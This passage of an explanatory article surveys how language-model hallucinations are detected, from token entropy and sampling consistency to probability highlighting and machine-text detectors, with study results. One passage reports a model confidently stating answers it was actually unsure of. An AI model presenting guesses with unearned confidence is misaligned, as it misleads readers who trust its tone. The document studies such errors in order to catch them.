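The method counts the word the model wrote among those with the same meaning. Suppose that after "The treaty was signed in" a model gives "Lisbon" 30%, "Lisboa" 5%, "Madrid" 10%, "1871" 35% and "secret" 20%, and writes "Lisbon". Its plain probability is only 30%, which looks doubtful. But "1871" and "secret" make different claims that could also be true, so the method excludes them. That leaves 35% for Lisbon under either name and 10% for Madrid, so the score is 35/45, or 78%. To score a whole claim, the method multiplies the scores of its words, leaving out function words like "the".

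The method's AUC was 0.66 on biographies by both Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, compared with 0.60 for token entropy, using labels from an automatic fact-checker. On 100 of Vicuna's claims that people had labelled, its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for entropy and 0.72 for the fact-checker, which can consult Wikipedia. Most of the 100 claims were true, so the method's lead over the fact-checker depends on a small number of errors. For GPT-3.5, whose provider revealed no more than five alternatives per token, the method's AUC was only 0.58.

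*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster version of the same idea. It starts from an answer that wrongly gives the price of a product as $1,699. After "$1,", the model gave substantial probability to both "699" and "499", which contradict each other. After the price, it was split between "an" and "the", but those don't contradict each other.

The method tells these cases apart without a second model by counting which tokens appear next to each candidate on Wikipedia. Two numbers can fill the same places in a sentence, so they share neighbours, and the method treats candidates that share neighbours as contradicting each other. It then combines these contradictions with the candidates' probabilities into an entropy-like score, which is high only if the probability is spread over candidates that contradict each other.

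The main test covered 9,359 hand-labelled claims by 16 models in English, French, German and Spanish. Claim-conditioned probability was still slightly ahead of the new method when averaged over all thresholds. But at thresholds strict enough to catch at most a fifth of the errors, an average of 78% of the claims that the new method flagged were wrong, against 69% for claim-conditioned probability. The new method added 5.6% to the time the model took to write the text, while claim-conditioned probability added 46% even on a graphics processor.

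The researchers also ran the method on a larger set of claims from *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025). Two OpenAI models, rather than people, had labelled these claims using Wikipedia, and the researchers kept only the answers on which both models agreed about every claim. The method maintained its balance of accuracy and speed on this set, but the test is cleaner than real use because it leaves out the disputed answers.

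### The mean and the maximum

An average over a whole answer can hide a spike. The Calibrated Entropy Score of Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, therefore uses the highest token entropy in the answer as well as the mean:

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F(\bar h)\cdot F(h_{\max})}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean entropy of the answer's tokens and $h_{\max}$ is the highest. $F(x)$ is the share of tokens in a reference collection of answers whose entropy is at most $x$. Ideally the reference answers are all correct, but the method works about as well with unlabelled answers if few of them are wrong.

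Suppose two answers have the same mean entropy, higher than that of 60% of reference tokens. The highest entropy in the first answer exceeds that of 80% of reference tokens, and the highest in the second exceeds that of 99%. The first answer scores 0.69 and the second 0.77, whereas a detector that used only the mean would score them equally.

Villani and colleagues tested ten models, including three from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, on eight sets of questions. They found that the score performed better than other methods that need only one run and no access to the model's internals, and was statistically indistinguishable from methods that need many samples. But it was only slightly better than mean entropy, with an average AUC over the eight sets of 0.665 versus 0.660 on Llama 3 8B and 0.678 versus 0.674 on GPT-4o-mini. Villani and colleagues also used the same answers to build the reference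 collection and to test the score, and the answers were short.

Their measurements also show how limited the signal is. For each model and question set, they compared the entropies of tokens in correct and hallucinated answers. The difference was statistically significant in 72 of 80 cases, but in the median case no cutoff separated the two groups by more than 10 percentage points. For example, if 30% of the tokens in hallucinated answers were above some cutoff, at least 20% of those in correct answers were too. This overlap is expected because most tokens in a wrong answer are ordinary words, so a detector has to find the few that matter.

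### Why the scores are hard to compare

Obeso and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.94 for entropy on TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. Gabriel and Wang got 0.79 for the same model, and Villani and colleagues got 0.73 for the closely related Llama 3 8B. Obeso's group took the highest entropy in the answer's entity, Gabriel and Wang took the first token's, and Villani's group averaged over the whole reply. They also used different samples of questions and different models to judge the answers. These choices make a bigger difference than most of the reported improvements from new methods.

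*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same prompts, answers and labels. The datasets covered summaries, code and tool use as well as trivia. The best detector depended on the task and the model. Methods that read a model's hidden states had the highest potential scores, but they did not reliably beat methods that use only probabilities. So probes' large lead on long answers may not carry over to other tasks.

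The newest models in these tests are Qwen3, OLMo 3, Llama 4 and the GPT-4.1 family. None of the studies tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so how well entropy marks those models' errors is unknown. In the trivia results above, entropy did worse on the larger model than on the smaller one, so it may also do worse on stronger models.

### Answers drawn from documents

The strongest link between entropy and error comes from a different setting. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026) had Llama 4 Maverick answer questions about financial filings using passages that a search program had found. They averaged the entropy over the first 30 tokens of each of 2,000 answers, and its correlation with the hallucination rate was 0.85. (This isn't comparable to an AUC of 0.85, because chance is 0 for a correlation and 0.5 for an AUC.) Of the answers averaging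 below about 0.9 bits, 94% agreed with the documents, while 72% of those above about 2.6 bits were hallucinated. These thresholds assume the paper used natural logarithms.

Errors are easier to detect when a model answers from retrieved text than when it writes a biography from memory. If the right passage is in the context, the model can copy the answer, which produces low entropy. If the passage is missing or misleading, the model may have nothing suitable to copy, and the probability spreads out. Entropy then largely reflects whether the search worked. The researchers examined 100 of the high-entropy failures and traced 67 to a top search result that was on the right subject but contradicted the facts.

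Two features of the test also favour entropy. The researchers chose misleading passages for the questions in order to raise entropy. An answer is "grounded" if it agrees with the documents, so an error copied from a filing would presumably count as grounded.

The result is still useful for deciding when to do more work. In the same study, a program accepted the quick answer when entropy was low and otherwise had a slower model read the full documents, which happened for 18.2% of questions. On one benchmark, the program got 56.9% right, against 58.4% when the slower model read everything, and overall it used 70.7% fewer tokens.

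### Confident errors

Every method that reads only the model's probabilities misses errors the model makes confidently. If the model gives nearly all its probability to a wrong date, the entropy is low, the ten samples agree and there are no contradicting alternatives to count. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked which protein a certain cancer drug targets sometimes named the right variant and sometimes the wrong one. Semantic entropy can detect that, but not a misconception that the model learned from its training text and repeats every time. Villani and colleagues describe the same limitation in their own score.

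Confident errors can come from missing knowledge. For example, models trained by Zucchet and colleagues made overconfident predictions about people who were not in their training data. Tuning may add to these errors, since it can lower the entropy of a model's predictions without giving it new facts.

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. *HACK* (2025) compared a model's answer to a question with its answer to a slightly different prompt, of the kind a user might naturally write. In some cases the model had the right answer available but gave a wrong one with high certainty. The paper calls this certainty misalignment and found it consistently enough to rule out noise. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had reported such errors earlier and found that existing methods for reducing hallucination did little about them.

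Sampling the same prompt ten more times would mostly repeat a confident error. Rewording the question may bring out the right answer if the model knows it, but if the model has learned a wrong date, someone has to look the date up. Probes might catch some errors of both kinds, because a hidden state can contain information that the final probabilities don't. Obeso and colleagues did not report how well their probes detected low-entropy errors, so it is unclear whether they do.

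## What a reader of generated text can infer

The error detectors described so far need a model's probabilities, its hidden states or many extra samples, but someone reading a biography in a chat window has only the text.

### Fluency, precision and repetition

A fluent sentence shows that the model has learned how such sentences usually go. In "She was born in Aarhus on 14 March 1931", the words around the date read smoothly because they were easy to predict, and they would read just as smoothly with any other date.

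Precision is also a poor sign that generated text is correct. A model may write "14 March" only because the biographies in its training text give a day and month at that point. Readers tend to take exactness as evidence of knowledge because a person who writes an exact date has usually looked it up. Confident wording is a poor sign too. Anthropic reports finding "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was in fact unsure of.

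Readers can easily mistake repetition in generated text for confirmation. Suppose an article dates a treaty to 1872 in its first paragraph and again in a timeline at the end. A model that copies the year from its own first paragraph might repeat it 98% of the time whether the year is right or wrong, so the repetition doesn't change the odds that it is right. Agreement between two historians working separately would be good evidence. If the second agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 5% of the time when the first is wrong, agreement multiplies the odds that the year is right by 19, which turns an even chance into 95%.

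Agreement between related details is weak evidence that they are correct. If a biography gives a birth year, a death year and an age at death, the three will usually agree, because the model can work out the third from the other two. Getting the same answer after asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation is also weak evidence, because the model can copy its first answer. But if an article gives 1872 in one place and 1871 in another for the same event, at least one is wrong.

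### Asking again in a fresh conversation

If a reader asks for a date again in a new conversation, the first answer is no longer in the context, so the model has to predict the date afresh, unless the chatbot carries over notes from earlier conversations. An open question, such as "When was the treaty signed?", is better than one that mentions 1872, because a model that lacks the fact may just copy the year from the question.

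If the two answers differ, the first was probably a draw from several candidates. If they match, the model may know the date, or it may have a habit of giving the same wrong one. Some invented numbers show how much the check is worth. Suppose a model has written 1,000 dates:

- It knows 600 of them and always gives the right one.
- For 300, it draws from eight years with the probabilities in the earlier treaty example, and those probabilities are accurate.
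- For the other 100, it gives the same wrong date every time.

| Result of the check | Dates | Share of first answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,000 | 34% |
| Two answers differ | 241 | 81% |
| Two answers agree | 759 | 19% |
| Five answers all agree | 701 | 14% |

One repeat exposes most of the guesses, and four expose almost all. No number of repeats exposes the 100 habitual errors, so the last figure can't fall much below 14%.

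In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models repeat their errors. They took questions that a model had got wrong and sampled 15 more answers to each, calling the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Asking the same question again would therefore have caught a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

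Tan and colleagues also found that different models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Asking a model from another developer is therefore a better check than asking the same model a third time. This check can still fail when both models learned the same misconception, and if they disagree, the reader knows only that at least one of them is wrong.

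When a model reasons before answering, its errors can be harder to detect by comparing repeated answers. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with written reasoning on and off, keeping the weights the same. Althoubi collected eight answers to each problem in five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. That chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 38% to 51% on one set of mathematics problems and from 65% to 77% on difficult science questions.

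Reasoning also reduced the models' errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. A reader would see fewer errors, but asking again would expose a smaller share of them. Althoubi did not test names or dates, where reasoning may help less because facts such as a stranger's birthday cannot be deduced.

### Marking up a biography

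Here is an invented paragraph about an invented Danish chemist, of the kind a chatbot might write:

> Helena Marsk was born in Aarhus, Denmark, on 14 March 1931. She studied chemistry at the University of Copenhagen and joined the Carlsberg Laboratory in 1958, where she worked on the enzymes that break starch down into sugar. Her best-known paper, written with Poul Lindqvist, appeared in 1964 and has about 2,300 citations. She died in 1998, aged 67.

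| Detail | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Born 14 March 1931 | Check first | Thousands of dates would fit, and nothing else in the paragraph points to this one. |
| Joined in 1958, paper in 1964, died in 1998 | Check first | Her birth year suggests a rough period for each event but not the year. |
| Poul Lindqvist | Check first | Many names would fit, and the model may have credited a real chemist with someone else's paper. |
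| About 2,300 citations | Check first | The number is arbitrary and changes over time. |
| Born in Aarhus | Check if it matters | A large city is a fair guess for any Danish chemist, so a guess would sometimes be right. |
| Chemistry at Copenhagen | Check if it matters | This is also a likely guess from the rest of her career. |
| Worked on starch enzymes | Check if it matters | Texts that mention her probably mention her subject, but a model could also infer it from the laboratory. |
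| Aarhus is in Denmark; enzymes break starch down into sugar | Probably safe | Training text repeats both facts often, and neither depends on her. |

"Aged 67" doesn't need its own mark. It fits the two dates, but it would fit even if the model had made up both.

The marks are judgements based on how many candidates fit, whether the context makes one more likely, and how often training text is likely to state the fact. They depend heavily on how well known the person is. In a paragraph about the physicist Niels Bohr, the birth date would move to "probably safe" because so many texts give it. For someone as obscure as Marsk, a reader should first check whether the person and the paper exist. If they do, a single good obituary could be enough to check most of the table.

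### How often current models get details wrong

Developers publish error rates for whole answers or for claims of all kinds, so it is hard to say how often a date or a surname is wrong.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on old ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch announcement put the hallucination rate, apparently from this test, at 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the figures changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later changed back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. OpenAI says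 the error rate in real use should be much lower, because it chose conversations in which errors were especially likely.

An older chart covers ordinary use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares models from the time of GPT-5, with web search available:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
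| GPT-5, with thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

A response from GPT-5 with thinking contained about 7.5 claims, including the wrong ones. If errors were independent, 29% of responses would have had at least one. Only 4.8% had a major error, so many of the errors were minor or occurred together in the same response. The error rate for dates and surnames alone could be well above the overall 4.5%, since the claims presumably include many that are easy to get right.

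Error rates also depend on how often a model declines to answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of test results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on a test of factual questions in several languages, the model got 12.1% wrong and answered "Unsure" to 55.2%. If it got the rest right, 27% of the answers it committed to were wrong. A later model, Mythos 5.1, declined less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. Anthropic says that it gave more correct and more incorrect answers as a result, and that its net score was slightly lower.

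With search, a model can copy a date from a page instead of guessing it, so the remaining errors come from misread pages, pages about a namesake and pages with wrong information. Olufadewa and colleagues found that misleading search results caused most of the high-entropy failures they examined.

When a model can search the web, asking it again is a weaker check, because the second search may return the same bad page. Two websites that agree may also have copied from each other. But search usually supplies a link, and opening it to see whether the page gives the same date for the same person is a much better test than judging the answer by its prose.

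### Showing readers the probabilities

If readers can't see the uncertainty, software could show it to them. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each worked on three short Python tasks, starting from code by OpenAI's Codex model that contained mistakes. In one task the code had no highlights. In another, the software highlighted every token with a probability below 0.694 (a surprisal above about half a bit). In the third, it highlighted the tokens a programmer was most likely to need to change.

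For that last set of highlights, the researchers asked nine other programmers to correct the same code, with six working on each task, and marked whatever at least four of the six had edited. The researchers set the probability threshold so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

| Average result | No highlights | Low probability | Likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit of 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
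| Tests that the code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters the programmer added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

In a study of 30 programmers, highlighting low-probability tokens brought no benefit on any measure. The programmers worked significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few participants.

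This may be because the probability-based method missed real errors and highlighted words such as "class", "if" and "return", along with new variable names, where the model could have continued in several ways without making a mistake. In one task it missed "end", which is not a Python keyword, and a wrong function name. In another, the only real error was an extra "0", which only the edit-based method highlighted. But the edit-based method had a large advantage because its highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code. The result shows that well-placed highlights can help, but not that software could place them as well in new code.

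Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) ran a larger test on prose in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw each word shaded red according to how improbable it was. A second group saw a confidence score for the whole answer, a third saw one for each step of the argument, and a control group saw no measure of uncertainty. Everyone could follow links and search the web.

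People who saw shaded words agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% in the control group. This held both when the model was right (88.6% against 82.7%) and when it was wrong (57.3% against 51.7%). Their own accuracy did not differ significantly from the control group's (64.8% against 65.7%). Neither of the other displays significantly improved accuracy. The group that saw a score for each step opened fewer links and searched the web less.

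The extra agreement may have arisen because readers took the unshaded words as confirmed. Another weakness was that the researchers averaged the log probabilities of a word's pieces, which hides a single very uncertain piece. If a model gives a surname a probability of 25%, and all of the uncertainty is in the first of its three pieces, the display would show 37% uncertainty instead of 75%. Participants were divided on the shading, though some found it a useful guide to what to check.

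Raw probability did not help in either study. The two studies used different tasks, people and displays, so the second is not a replication of the first. Neither tested the methods that count only contradictory alternatives, which should leave words like "return" unmarked.

### Whether predictable text is machine-written

Some tools use predictability to judge whether a machine wrote a text. *GLTR* (2019) presents an early one, the Giant Language model Test Room, which runs a text through a language model and shows how probable each word was, how high it ranked among the model's predictions and how uncertain the model was at that point. According to *DeepTrust* (2022), the display improved people's detection of generated text by 18 percentage points.

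*GLTR* assumes that programs avoid the least likely words when they sample. With top-k sampling and a $k$ of 40, for example, no word ranks below 40th. If 5% of the words people write rank below 40th, and each word is independent, a 300-word text by a person would contain no such word only about once in five million cases, so the absence of such words would be nearly conclusive evidence that a program wrote the text. A 20-word message by a person would contain none 36% of the time. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) describes later detectors, including one that feeds GLTR's output to a neural network, and cites research on how text length and sampling method affect detection.

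The calculation assumes that the tool uses the same model that wrote the text. A word that ranked third for the writing model might rank 200th for another. *DeepTrust* reports that GLTR worked well on text from GPT-2 and BERT but worse on text from other models. The sampling method matters as much. When Cao and colleagues sampled from base models without any cutoff, the resulting text was, on average, less predictable to those models than human text, so a tool that looks for predictable text would have taken it for human.

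The tool usually lacks the prompt as well. If someone asks a chatbot for an article about the Treaty of Lisbon of 1871, the chatbot can copy the place and the year from the request with almost no surprisal. A tool that has only the article might assign them as much surprisal as in the first example, 8 bits for "Lisbon" and 9 for the year. The text then seems to contain 17 bits of surprisal that a person supplied. *GLTR* lists hidden prompts of this kind as a possible limitation, although a preliminary check found that their influence faded fairly quickly as the text went on.

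People also write predictable text. A standard contract clause consists largely of set phrases, and a model may have memorised a famous speech word for word. Both would look machine-written to a test based on predictability.
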